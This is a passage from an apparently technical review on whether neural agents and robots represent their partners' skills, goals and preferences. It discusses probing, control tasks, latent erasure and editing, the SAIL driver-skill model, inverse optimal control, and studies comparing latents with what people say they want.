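Unlike ToMnet, which was built to predict, the recurrent network in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) had no prediction task. The researchers trained it to play *Overcooked* with partners for a shared reward, and asked whether it would come to represent them anyway. The network carried a memory of 128 numbers from one moment to the next. Its partners could prepare ingredients or serve soup, and the researchers set how long each partner had to wait between actions in each job. The network had an extra action that decided which job its partner did.

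The researchers then paired the software with 46 partners in five kitchens and trained linear probes to read each partner's two speeds from the software's memory. At the start of a game, the probes did no better than a probe given random numbers. They improved as the game went on, and did best on software that had trained with many partners and could assign their jobs. They did less well on software that had trained with a single partner, and worst on software that had trained with many partners but couldn't assign jobs.

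The software's behaviour fits the probe results. The version that did best tended to give partners the job they were faster at. In a separate test, the researchers trained software with partners whose speeds could change during a game. When a partner's speeds swapped halfway through, the software reassigned the partner and the rate of soup production recovered. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that software learns to model its partner when doing so helps with decisions. They also found that when the software's own character was too quick, the software learned to ignore its partner's speeds.

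The second-place result complicates this conclusion. Training with only one partner does not reward software for telling partners apart, yet the software's memory still contained readable information about their speeds. This is probably because soups and onions appear sooner with a fast partner, so any memory of the kitchen will partly reflect the partner's speed. Some of what a probe finds may be a by-product of remembering the kitchen.

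The comparison also has practical weaknesses. It rests on few networks, because the researchers kept only the best of five training runs for each kitchen. For the software that couldn't assign jobs, they switched the partner's job halfway through, so that software's experience differed in other ways too.

All the partners worked towards the same reward and did whichever job the software assigned them, so the study could detect differences in competence but not in preference. For example, it could not distinguish a fast cook who loves cooking from one who hates it.

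The skill that Zhang and colleagues read from their *Overcooked* latent has the same limitation. Their linear probe for a partner's stage of training became more accurate during a game. It worked on software that had trained with a range of partners, but not on software that had trained only with itself. When they applied the probe to games with human players, those it classed as "late-stage" reported the most experience with *Overcooked* on average, though the probe's classes matched reported experience only loosely.

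The software also acted differently depending on the partner's skill. With a well-trained partner, it put an onion in the nearest pot, which the partner would probably help fill. With a poorly trained one, it used the pot that needed only one more onion. Zhang and colleagues say their latent captures a partner's broad skill, but not the details of what the partner intends to do.

### Partners who want different things

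Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026), in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, point out that in most research on teamwork with unfamiliar partners, everyone gets the same reward. In their foraging game, each player might want apples, oranges, plums or some combination, and some fruit takes two players to collect. All players had the same collecting ability, so partners differed in their goals but not in that skill. The software also received a noisy signal of its partner's goals.

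The experiment compared two versions of the software, one of which also learned a ten-number latent by predicting its partner's actions. The latent raised the average score by only 5.5% with a clear signal, but by 95.2% with a very noisy one and 142.6% with none. It therefore helped most when the software had to work out its partner's goals from behaviour, which is indirect evidence that it carried information about those goals. But a latent that only forecast which fruit the partner would approach next might have helped in the same way, and the experiment didn't include a probe that could have distinguished the two.

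*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) comes closer to a direct test. It reports on a network trained to predict goal-directed behaviour in a grid world. The training data had no goal labels, but linear probes could still decode the agents' current subgoals from the network's deeper layers. The probes became less accurate when the network had trained for more than 100,000 steps, so further training can make a goal harder to decode.

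Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, show how easily a probe for goals can mislead. They trained three agents to cover three landmarks, one each, and used linear probes to predict from one agent's network where another would end up. At first some of the probes were almost perfect. But each agent had developed a favourite landmark, and one went to the same place in 99% of successful episodes, so a probe could predict its destination almost perfectly by giving the same answer every time.

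The researchers then shuffled the agents' roles in every episode so that no agent could have a fixed favourite landmark. The probe's accuracy was now 50% to 70%, compared with 33% for guessing. It was also more accurate on the network's first hidden layer than on the raw observations, so the network had made the information easier to read. The probe predicted the landmark where an agent finished, which the researchers call the agent's "intention", but an agent might aim for one landmark and then give way to another agent.

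### What a probe can show

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) explains that limiting probes to simple functions, usually linear ones, avoids trivial successes. A complex enough probe could compute a partner's goal from a complete record of her movements, so its success would reveal little about how the network had organised that record.

Simple probes can also learn a task by themselves. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a check for this in language research. Its probes read a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from a network's internal state. For the *control task*, Hewitt and Liang gave every word a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe could learn these labels only by memorising each word's label. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus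 its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The second probe was slightly more accurate on the real task, but its result is much weaker evidence about the network because it learned the control task almost as well.

The same check would be useful for partner latents. Mon-Williams and colleagues recorded 20 games with each partner in each kitchen, then trained their probes on 16 and tested them on the other four, so every partner in the test had also appeared in training. If a partner's games produce similar memory states, a linear probe using 128 numbers can fit almost any assignment of speeds to 46 partners. The probe might then be identifying the partner and outputting the speed paired with it in training, rather than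 decoding a representation of speed.

Giving each partner a random speed as a control would test this. The researchers instead compared the probe with one that received random numbers, which couldn't do so because random numbers don't identify a partner. Testing the probe on partners that weren't in its training data would be simpler. The weakness applies to all three versions of the software, so it casts more doubt on what the probes read than on which version they read best.

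According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, low selectivity makes it unclear whether a probe has used relevant structure or spurious features. It doesn't prove that the property is absent. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe scored 74.48% on a control task, which made it look unselective, although the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on a control task comes only from the probe. A latent that clearly identifies each partner would let even a simple probe learn a control task's random labels.

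Another problem is that the probe may read something that is only correlated with the property. Suppose half the simulated partners want blue and half want red, and that 80% of those who want blue are skilled and 80% of those who want red are unskilled. A probe that reads only skill will identify the goal correctly 80% of the time.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in language models. Its probes predict whether a state from one stage of a model's reasoning will help the model when inserted elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could succeed just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than this control, by averages of 0.284 and 0.263 for the two models,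 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The equivalent for partners would be to shuffle the goal labels among partners of equal skill. If the original probe does clearly better than one trained on the shuffled labels, it must be using information besides skill. A programmer can also keep goal and skill from being correlated by simulating every combination of the two equally often.

It also helps to run the same probe on the robot's raw input for comparison. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, did this for self-driving software, with probes that predicted where nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later. The networks' internal states gave better predictions than the raw inputs, but the improvement came mostly from simple cases, such as vehicles going straight. In near-collisions, the networks often failed to represent the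 dangerous vehicle's movements in time, even though the software drove well on average.

None of these checks shows that a robot uses the information the probe finds. A latent might contain a clear record of a partner's favourite colour that has no effect on the robot's actions. To find out, researchers have to change the latent and see whether the robot acts differently.

### Erasing part of a latent

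The crudest change is to give the network the wrong latent. Rabinowitz and colleagues did this by shuffling ToMnet's latents between agents. With the correct latent, ToMnet typically gave an agent's actual next move a probability of about 48%. With another agent's latent, this fell to about 18%, well below the 33% from a version without any memory of the agent. ToMnet clearly relied on its latents, but the shuffle replaced everything in them at once, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from the wrong preference.

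The software in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) stores separate estimates about itself and its teammates, so a researcher can replace one estimate with, for instance, zero and measure the change in reward. If replacing the estimates about teammates lowers the reward, the software was using them to coordinate. Yang and colleagues ran a similar test by zeroing their forecast of a hidden partner.

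Most latents don't have a labelled number for each property, so researchers first have to find where each one is encoded. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) lists three methods for removing information that a linear probe can read: INLP (Ravfogel et al., 2020), amnesic probing (Elazar et al., 2021) and LEACE (Belrose et al., 2023). INLP trains a linear probe, removes the direction the probe uses, and repeats this until no linear probe can find the property. Amnesic probing then checks whether removing the property has changed the network's behaviour.

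The rotated latent from the previous section shows how this works. Its two numbers, u and v, each mix a partner's goal g with her skill s, and the log-odds that she takes blue are g + s. A probe estimates the goal from u + v, so the researcher removes that direction. This lowers the forecast of blue from 88% to 50% for a partner with g = 2 and s = 0, but leaves it at 88% for one with g = 0 and s = 2. Setting v to zero instead would lower both forecasts to 50%, because v mixes goal and skill.

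Erasure can still mislead. If a latent stores only the sum g + s, probes for goal and skill both read that sum, and erasing it brings both forecasts to 50%. A researcher who tested only the first partner would conclude that the network had used her goal, although the latent did not store it separately. The test therefore has to include partners whose forecasts should not change.

### Editing a latent and watching the robot

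Replacing a property is more informative than erasing it, because the researcher can predict a particular new behaviour. In an *interchange intervention*, the researcher takes one property from a source latent and puts it into a target latent. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, write the edited latent as

A⁻¹[ (I − D) A(target) + D A(source) ].

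The function A rearranges the latent so that each property has its own place, and A⁻¹ reverses this. D selects the property to copy, while I − D keeps everything else. Distributed Alignment Search learns A from examples of how the behaviour should change.

Suppose we copy the goal of the partner with g = 2 and s = 0 into the latent of the partner with g = 0 and s = 2. For the rotated latent, A undoes the rotation, D replaces the goal, and A⁻¹ rotates the result back. The edited latent describes a partner with g = 2 and s = 2, and the forecast of blue rises from 88% to 98%.

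Copying a skill of 2 into the latent of a partner with g = 2 and s = 0 would change the forecast in exactly the same way, so a better test would use a robot action that depends only on the partner's goal. If the robot has learned to hand partners the block they want, copying a goal should change which block it offers, but copying a skill should not.

Jeon and colleagues made an edit of this kind in their work on driving. In cases where the network had mispredicted another vehicle's path, they changed its internal state to contain the correct prediction. The car's planned path then often became safer. However, they read that plan from the network with another probe, so the result shows that one internal signal affects another, which is weaker evidence than a change in how the car drives.

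*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers* sets a stricter standard for networks with memory. A single edit must produce the intended sequence of events, not just change the next reading. Its effect must also differ from that of no edit, a random edit or an edit to the wrong property. For a robot at the table, one edit might have to make it offer blue for several rounds, unless the partner's behaviour gives it a reason to stop.

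### When an edit misleads

An edited latent may be one that the network would never produce. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a network whose natural states all lie within a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1), both on the circle's edge, gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle at 1.41 from the centre. The edited latent with g = 2 and s = 2 has the same problem if no partner in training was both skilled and fond of blue.

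In tests, three common ways of editing networks, including Distributed Alignment Search, all moved internal states away from their natural range. This is harmless if the change doesn't affect the rest of the network, but it can activate parts of the network that are normally inactive.

In a small constructed example, a network sorts inputs into classes A and B. Adding the average difference between the two classes to the network's internal state for a B changed its answer to A, which seemed to confirm that this difference is what distinguishes the classes. For one input, though, the change came entirely from a unit that never responds to a real A, and moving the edited state back into the natural range removed the effect. In an extended version of the example, the same edit looked harmless in one context and produced a third answer in another.

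Grant and colleagues also cite Sutter and colleagues' argument that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently flexible A can match any explanation to a network. This is a reason to keep A simple, and the same problem arises with powerful probes.

Grant and colleagues' remedy is to penalise the distance between an edited state and the average of natural states that have the desired properties. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty of this kind brought edited states closer to natural ones without making the edits less accurate. In artificial examples, edits that stayed closer to the natural range also worked better on new cases. Grant and colleagues warn that the penalty reduces the risk of activating hidden parts of the network but doesn't remove it.

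Simulated partners make the comparison easy. To test the edited latent with g = 2 and s = 2, a researcher can program a partner with those settings, let the robot work with that partner, and record the latent the robot computes. If the two latents are far apart, or lead the robot to offer different blocks, the edit is poor evidence about how the robot normally uses a partner's goal.

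## Separating skill from other causes in models of human behaviour

Researchers can check a latent against the program that runs a simulated partner, but real people have no such program. Researchers can still measure some causes of people's behaviour separately and train a latent to match the measurements. *Disentangled Skill Representations for Predictive Human Modeling*, by Mariah Schrum and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute, does this for the skill of racing drivers and baseball players. Their method, SAIL (Skill Abstraction with Interpretable Latents), is designed for software that coaches people or works with them. They also trained a reduced version of SAIL, and comparing the two versions gives unusually direct evidence that latents can predict people's behaviour equally well and still differ in what they represent.

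### How SAIL represents skill

The researchers distinguish skill from *performance*, how well a person does on one occasion. A tired driver may drive a slow lap without having lost any skill. LILI computes a new latent before every round, but SAIL gives each person a single latent that is used to help predict all of her laps, so variation between laps tends to average out.

As the researchers point out, a lasting latent need not represent skill. It could just summarise a person's average behaviour or preferred driving style. They therefore restrict how it can affect the predictions. For each racetrack, they take an example lap from the best driver and several typical patterns from novices' laps. The person's latent determines how to combine the novice patterns and how to blend the result with the expert's lap:

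predicted lap = α × expert lap + (1 − α) × novice lap.

The number α lies between 0 and 1 and can change from one point on the track to the next. If the expert enters a corner at 100 km/h and the novice at 60 km/h, an α of 0.75 gives a predicted speed of 90 km/h.

The latent also has six *slices*, one each for vehicle handling, gaze, know-how, control inputs, physical ability and perceptual ability. In *A Data-Driven Framework for Skill Representation*, Schrum, Morgan and colleagues (2025) had defined measurements of these subskills with help from coaches. For example, the greatest sideways force a driver reaches in a cornering drill indicates handling, and a written test indicates know-how. During training, a second network predicts these measurements from the predicted lap.

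To make each slice represent its own subskill, the researchers swap slices between people. They might replace one driver's handling slice with another's and leave the other five unchanged. No real lap exists for this combination, so they don't score the predicted lap. They only require the handling measurements predicted from it to match the second driver's.

The racing data came from 95 people, ranging from novices to experts, who drove 1,545 laps in a simulator. Seventy of them drove at least ten laps on one track, and 25 drove four laps on each of four tracks. The baseball data included only 74 recorded trials from 13 players. The researchers also created artificial players by stretching, scaling and adding noise to the recorded swings.

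### Equal predictions from different slices

The researchers compared the predictions of the full version of SAIL with those of the reduced version, which left out the swaps. They used the root mean squared error, which measures the typical distance between predicted and real laps. On familiar tracks, the error was 2.75 with or without the swaps. On new tracks, it was 6.37 with them and 6.50 without, a negligible difference given how much the results varied.

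The slices, however, were very different. The *alignment ratio* is a slice's accuracy in predicting measurements of its own subskill divided by its average accuracy in predicting those of the other subskills. If the handling slice predicts handling measurements with an accuracy of 0.65 and the rest with an average accuracy of 0.20, its ratio is 0.65 / 0.20, or 3.25. A slice that predicted everything equally well would have a ratio of 1. For racing, SAIL scored 3.25 with the swaps and 1.24 without them.

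A coach who looked at a driver's gaze slice would therefore learn mainly about gaze from the full version, but almost as much about the driver's other subskills from the reduced version. The prediction errors could not have revealed this difference. SAIL confirms with data from real drivers what the earlier example of the rotated latent showed with invented numbers.

The reduced version of SAIL may contain just as much information about each subskill as the full version, but spread across the whole latent. Its low alignment ratio doesn't rule this out, because the rotated latent would have a ratio of 1 even though it keeps both goal and skill.

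We also can't be sure that the swaps caused the difference. The researchers describe the reduced version as training "only with behavioral prediction", which suggests that they also removed the skill measurements. Another network in the comparison used the measurements without any swaps and reached a ratio of 2.40, although its prediction error was 4.87. But whether the swaps or the measurements were responsible, they changed what the slices represented without changing how well SAIL predicted laps.

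Two other measures changed less. The first, which checks whether swapping a slice mainly affects the lap features it should, was 0.93 with the swaps and 0.89 without. The second, which compares a slice's influence on its own feature with that of the other slices, was 2.11 with the swaps and 1.76 without. Neither difference is clear, given the variation between test runs. In baseball, the full version had an alignment ratio of only 0.76, so its slices predicted other subskills better than their own. The reduced version's ratio was 0.42.

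### What a coach's ratings can confirm

A professional coach rated 22 drivers whose data the researchers had kept out of training. The researchers also gave each driver one overall score, based on how far the driver's SAIL latent lay along the line from the average novice to the average expert. These scores correlated with the coach's ratings at 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.94). This is good evidence that the latent reflects what an expert recognises as driving ability. But the result concerns only the overall score, so it doesn't show that the gaze slice represents gaze or that the handling slice represents handling.

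The latent also improved a program that predicts what an instructor will tell a driver. In data from 38 drivers, the latent raised the program's score from 0.541 to 0.595 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed instructions and false alarms. Giving the program the driver's lap times instead raised the score to 0.573. Lap times alone therefore gave more than half of the improvement, but the latent added information beyond overall speed.

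SAIL's estimates for the same driver were almost identical across repeated laps, with a similarity of 0.995. The researchers treat this as evidence that the latent represents lasting skill. They assumed skill stayed roughly constant because nobody received coaching during the study, although some drivers may have improved with practice. Other lasting traits, such as a dislike of risk or a habit of braking early, could also produce an equally stable latent.

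The researchers chose the subskills and how to measure them in advance, and they acknowledge that the measurements may be incomplete or biased. They did not measure what the drivers wanted. One driver may have cared only about lap time, while another may have wanted mainly to drive smoothly or avoid crashing.

### When caution looks like a lack of skill

Suppose the expert enters a corner at 100 km/h, the novice pattern is 60 km/h, and two new drivers both enter at 70 km/h. One would lose control at any higher speed. The other could manage 95 km/h but doesn't want to risk a spin. If they also drive the rest of the lap alike, SAIL gives them the same latent, with an α of 0.25 at this corner. This is because the researchers fit each new driver by fixing the networks and adjusting only the latent until it reproduces that driver's laps.

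The researchers' distinction between skill and performance doesn't solve this problem. They treat risk-taking as a temporary influence on performance. One unusually careful lap will have little effect on a driver's long-term average, but if she is careful on every lap, her caution is as persistent as her skill. The researchers list "overcautious" driving among the low-skill strategies that the novice patterns can represent.

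That may be reasonable in a racing school, where students come to learn to drive fast and a coach would treat early braking as a fault. It would be less reasonable for software that helps people on ordinary roads. The driver who can't control the car at higher speeds may welcome practice or help with steering, but the cautious driver may want the software to leave her speed alone.

The separate drills could help distinguish the two drivers. If the cautious driver reached a high sideways force in the cornering drill, her slow laps would look more like a choice. But she might hold back in the drill as well. The coach's ratings are also inconclusive, since a coach who sees only slow, careful laps may conclude that the driver lacks skill.

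### Estimating what a partner can do

When a person repeatedly leaves a bulky object for a household robot to carry, she may have chosen that division of labour, or she may be unable to lift the object. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to motivate a method that estimates capabilities explicitly. *Ad hoc teamwork* means working with an unfamiliar partner without arranging in advance how to cooperate.

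Their method describes a partner by a list of yes-or-no capabilities, such as whether she can pick things up in the kitchen. After each task, the robot's software tries out hundreds of possible lists. For each one, it plans how the team would do the task if the list were correct and compares the plan with what the team did. It keeps the lists whose plans come close enough. If more than half of the lists it has kept so far include a capability, the robot assumes the partner has it.

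Each entry in the list has a meaning from the start, unlike the numbers in LILI's latent, and the robot can reuse the list in a new task with the same partner. But the robot must already know the goal and the reward function. In a simulated household, for example, the researchers told the robot the penalty for the person handling each kind of object. With this information, the robot made almost no errors in judging 20 capabilities after five tasks.

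Knowing a partner's capabilities was not enough to predict what the partner would do in a version of *Overcooked*, where a team can prepare a dish in several equally good ways. After five tasks with simulated partners, the robot misjudged 18% to 20% of the ten capabilities. It assigned its partners fewer impossible actions than software that assumed they could do everything. But two of the three kinds of partner still had to correct the robot's choices about as often as before. The robot's numbers had clear meanings, yet it often couldn't predict which plan its partner would follow. SAIL without the swaps predicted laps well, even though its slices had no clear meaning.

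Tisnikar and colleagues also recorded 225 games with 15 people. The game's interface blocked certain actions, so the researchers knew what each person could do. Their original method did badly because people often followed a different plan from the one it had computed, which led it to reject the correct list of capabilities. A revised method compared each person's behaviour with up to 50 plans for each possible list of capabilities. The share of capabilities identified wrongly fell from 49% to 29% under the first set of restrictions, from 75% to 39% under the second and from 46% to 27% under the third.

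Those errors are still large. The first set of restrictions stopped people from handling any of the three vegetables, so a robot that assumed they could do everything would have been wrong about three capabilities in ten, or 30%. The revised method's 29% error rate is hardly better. The study also imposed the restrictions through the game, and these are simpler to estimate than a real person's strength or dexterity.

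Tisnikar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't model preferences. If a person can carry plates but hates it, and the reward function leaves out her dislike, the robot may conclude that she can't carry them. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020) found a similar problem with simulated people. Estimates of their expertise were less accurate when the method assumed everyone had the same preferences than when it estimated preferences and expertise together. More data improved the joint estimates but not those that assumed shared preferences.

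Assuming a fixed goal can make sense when researchers have given people a clear task. The model in *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words* (2026) does this, and uses each person's choices and response times to estimate how she acts and spends effort. But a model with a fixed goal can't reveal that two people wanted different things.

### Separating costs from noise

Scientists who study movement often assume that people act to keep their expected costs low, given how well they can see and how steadily they can move. These costs may include missing a target and making an effort. *Inverse optimal control* infers the costs from recorded movements, much as inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards. Its models can represent costs separately from noise in the senses and muscles.

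Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor*, treat the noise as known and infer only the costs. In their model, larger movement commands produce more variable movements. In simulated reaching, the average error in the inferred costs was 0.027 on a logarithmic scale. It rose to 1.766 when they ignored this source of noise, and to 0.702 when they held the noise constant at its correct average. A robot that misjudges how unsteady a person's hand is could therefore badly misjudge what she is trying to achieve, even if it has only three costs to infer. The method also convincingly reproduced a monkey's recorded reaches, but nobody could check the costs it inferred against the monkey's real ones.

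A later method estimates costs and noise together. Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, test it on a simulated agent that has to reach a target in a room with a light. The agent judges its position less accurately the farther it is from the light, so it may go to the light first to find out where it is. But an agent that simply liked the light might take a similar path. The agent's total cost is

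(final distance from target)² + Σ [ ½u² + c(x − 5)² ],

where the sum runs over the steps of the journey, u is the size of each movement and x is the agent's horizontal position. The light is at x = 5, and c measures how much the agent likes being near it. A separate number, σ, determines how poorly the agent sees. The typical error in its view of its position is σ times its horizontal distance from the light. With σ at 0.2, this error is 0.8 when the agent is four units away but only 0.2 when it is one unit away.

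The researchers set c to zero, so the agent had no liking for the light. Their method recovered this, and its estimate of σ was close to the true value. An older method, which did not model the agent's sight, wrongly attributed the detour to a liking for that side of the room. A robot could make the same mistake about someone who carries each part to a lamp before fitting it. If it thought she liked standing there, it might move her chair to the lamp, when brighter light at the table would help her more.

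This success depended on a great deal of prior knowledge. The researchers specified how the agent moves, how darkness affects its sight and which kinds of quantities it might try to minimise, leaving only a few numbers to estimate. The simulated agent also planned its movements as the method assumes. The researchers expect ambiguous solutions to become a problem when many more quantities are unknown.

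### Testing the noise estimates on people

Experimenters can test some of these estimates on people, because they can measure perception separately. Straub and Rothkopf (2022), in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, reanalysed data from three people who had used a mouse to follow a blurred, randomly moving blob. A person's cursor may lag behind the blob because she can't see it clearly, her hand is unsteady, she is saving effort, or she has a mistaken idea of how it moves. Their fullest model has a separate term for each of these causes, while a simpler model attributes all of the lag to poor perception.

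The same three people also took a standard test in which they judged the blob's position without having to follow it. Excluding the faintest blob, the simpler model's estimates of perceptual uncertainty averaged 3.46 times those from the test. The fuller model reduced this to 2.39 times, so it removed some, but not all, of the effects of movement and effort. The original paper reported ratios half as large because its code multiplied by √2 where it should have divided, as Straub and Rothkopf explained in a *Correction* (2024).

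The fuller model also predicted the movements far better than the simpler one. But its estimates of perceptual uncertainty were still more than twice those from the standard test. Even when a model has a separate term for each cause, then, good prediction doesn't guarantee accurate estimates. Standard perceptual tests sometimes disagree with each other too, so the model may not be responsible for the whole difference. The researchers had no comparable test of how much each person minded the effort.

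Even accurate estimates of these costs would not necessarily be preferences. The models count effort as a cost alongside missing the target, but it remains unclear whether a person's dislike of effort is part of what she wants. The models also have no term for habit, so if she moved the mouse in a particular way only because she always had, they would have to attribute the movement to her costs, her beliefs or noise.

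### Two reasons for stopping short

A person may reach for a block 50 cm away and stop 2 cm short because she misjudges the distance or because she wants to save effort. Suppose one person expects blocks to be about 40 cm away. In good light, she weights what she sees at 80% and her expectation at 20%, so she judges the distance to be 48 cm. Another person judges the distance correctly but moves only 96% of the way to save effort. Both stop at 48 cm, and observing more reaches under the same conditions wouldn't distinguish the two causes.

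Dimmer light would reveal the difference between the two people. If the first person then gives equal weight to what she sees and what she expects, she stops at 45 cm. The second still stops at 48 cm on average, although her reaches vary more. This assumes that the light affects only how well they see, and doesn't make them more careful or less willing to make an effort.

Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024) simulated an experiment of this kind in *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors*. Their method had difficulty separating a person's expectations from her aversion to effort when all 90 reaches were made at one level of visual uncertainty, but it estimated both precisely when the reaches were split evenly between two levels.

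They also applied the method to data from people throwing bean bags, sliding a simulated puck and producing a set amount of force. They could not tell from one person's puck data which kind of cost best explained her behaviour. In the force task, their estimate of what a person expected changed greatly with the kind of cost they assumed. They recommend experiments that vary perceptual uncertainty while keeping either expectations or costs the same.

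## Comparing latents with what people say they want

Unlike the monkey in the reaching experiment, people can tell researchers what they are trying to do. If a partner latent represents what people want, it should help predict what they say.

A direct test at the tower table might involve a hundred people. Each person builds towers with the robot for half an hour, and the robot computes a latent for her. She then privately tells the researchers how she would rank the colours for her tower if every block were already in her hand. The researchers train a probe on the latents and rankings of 70 people, then use it to predict the other 30 people's rankings from their latents, so that it can't succeed by recognising people it was trained on.

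Researchers would then use the same latents to predict what the 30 people want in a new task, such as filling a shelf with coloured boxes. A latent that stores only "takes red when red is near" should predict these wants poorly. The probe should also predict better than simpler methods, such as assigning everyone the average ranking or counting how often each person took each colour.

A brief search found no study that has run this test on a learned partner latent, although one may exist. The closest is *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which 21 people made pizzas with a robot arm. The researchers offered each participant a set of preferences, such as adding the cheese before the sauce or keeping only one ingredient at a time on the shared table. The participant picked one and then made three pizzas from ingredients that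 the robot passed. The researchers used the noisily rational formula to estimate eight weights from each participant's own actions, and compared these with the preference they had picked.

A robot acting on these weights would have failed to take the best action for her chosen preference 33% of the time. The error rate was 47% with weights estimated only from button presses, which signalled whether the robot's behaviour was acceptable, and 36% with weights estimated from both kinds of evidence. The experiment was too small to show clearly which method was best.

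The researchers decided in advance what each of the eight weights meant, so the weights were not a learned latent. Participants also chose from a menu, and the experimenter went through examples to make sure they understood their choice. A participant with no opinion about cheese and sauce could have just followed the rule they had picked.

Candon and colleagues assume that the same weights describe what a person does and what she wants the robot to do. Research on driving shows that the two can differ. In *MAVERIC*, Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023) learned a three-number latent from how people drove in a simulator. They trained it partly to predict drivers' own reports of how aggressive they were, so that moving the latent in one direction made a self-driving car more aggressive. They then had 24 new drivers ride in a car that copied each driver's own style and in more aggressive and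 more cautious versions. More than a fifth preferred the aggressive version to the copy, and more than a quarter preferred the cautious one.

A latent could therefore describe perfectly how these people drive and still be a poor guide to how they want to be driven. Schrum and colleagues looked for traits that might explain the difference and found, for example, that more conscientious people tended to rate the cautious car as more competent than the copy. They did not test whether the latent itself predicted which car a person would prefer. *Drive My Way* also learns a code for each driver. Its subtitle calls the method "preference alignment", but the method matches drivers' long-term habits and relies on their instructions to learn what they want at the moment.

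### When skill explains the match

Suppose researchers run the direct test, reduce each person's latent to a single score, and find that it correlates at 0.6 with how much people say they want blue. Suppose also that the score correlates at 0.7 with skill at the long reach, and that skill correlates at 0.6 with stated preference, perhaps because people enjoy what they do well. Even if the score were related to people's answers only through skill, its correlation with them would be 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

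A *partial correlation* measures how closely two quantities are related after removing what a third can predict about each of them. Here it is

(0.6 − 0.7 × 0.6) / √[ (1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.6²) ] = 0.18 / 0.571 ≈ 0.32.

Among people with the same measured skill, those with higher latent scores still tend to want blue more. But the latent score adds much less than would be expected from the original 0.6. Skill alone accounts for 36% of the variation in people's answers, and adding the latent score raises that to 42%.

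The remaining correlation of 0.32 may also come from skill. A few timed reaches measure skill only roughly, so adjusting for them removes only part of its influence. Suppose that 70% of the variation in the measured scores reflects real differences in skill and the rest is random error. True skill would then correlate at 0.7 / √0.7 = 0.84 with the latent score and at 0.6 / √0.7 = 0.72 with stated preference. Multiplying these gives 0.6, which equals the original correlation, so the partial correlation would be zero if the researchers could measure skill perfectly.

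Random error in people's answers has the opposite effect. If skill were measured perfectly but only 70% of the variation in the answers reflected real differences in preference, the true partial correlation would be about 0.43.

Adjusting for skill can also remove information about preferences. Someone who loves blue may practise the long reach until she is good at it. Her skill is then partly a result of her preference, so adjusting for it will understate how well a latent detects that preference.

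The adjustment also accounts only for skill, and two equally skilled people may still differ in their habits, in how tired they are or in how they respond to robots. The latents in *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (2021) were related to people's tendency to correct a robot too much, too little or too late, and to their gender. If any of these differences are related to stated preferences, a latent could predict people's answers without representing what they want.

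Many robot experiments are too small to detect a partial correlation of 0.32. With 40 participants, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0 to 0.57. Parekh and Losey's tower study had 11 participants, and with that few, even the original correlation of 0.6 would have an interval from about 0 to 0.88. Researchers would need nearly 80 people for an 80% chance of detecting a true partial correlation of 0.32.

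### Preferences about the task and about the robot

A person may want a blue tower and also want the robot to keep out of her way. The first preference is about the task and the second is about the robot, and a latent might predict either without the other. Preferences about the robot can be more specific. *Text2Interaction* (Thumm, Agia and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to work out from a single instruction what the robot should do, which path it should take and how fast or gently it should move. Of the study's 18 participants, 83% agreed that the robot took their preferences into account.

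In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) let people adjust a software partner in *Overcooked*. During training, they randomly varied the partner's extra rewards and penalties for jobs such as delivering dishes and putting onions in pots, so it learned to behave differently at different settings. People could then encourage or discourage each job, or leave it neutral.

The 116 participants earned a bonus for every dish. In each of two kitchens, they played three rounds with each of three partners: one they could adjust, one whose fixed settings they could see and one whose settings were hidden. They chose one of the three for a final round, and were most likely to pick the partner they could adjust. On a 21-step scale, they also rated that partner 1.39 steps more enjoyable than the one with hidden settings when the score was the same. Each extra dish raised enjoyment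 by 1.23 steps, so being able to adjust the partner added slightly more enjoyment than one extra dish.

In three of the five kitchens, people tended to encourage the robot to do one job and discourage it from doing the other, although other settings scored as well or better on average. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that people wanted a predictable partner. But people may instead have wanted to do one of the jobs themselves, or not known which settings scored best. Discouraging the robot from delivering dishes could express a preference about the robot or about the task, and the researchers would have to ask participants which it was. Researchers could adapt this design to test directly whether a latent represents what people want, by training it on the rounds with hidden settings and using it to predict the settings people choose later.

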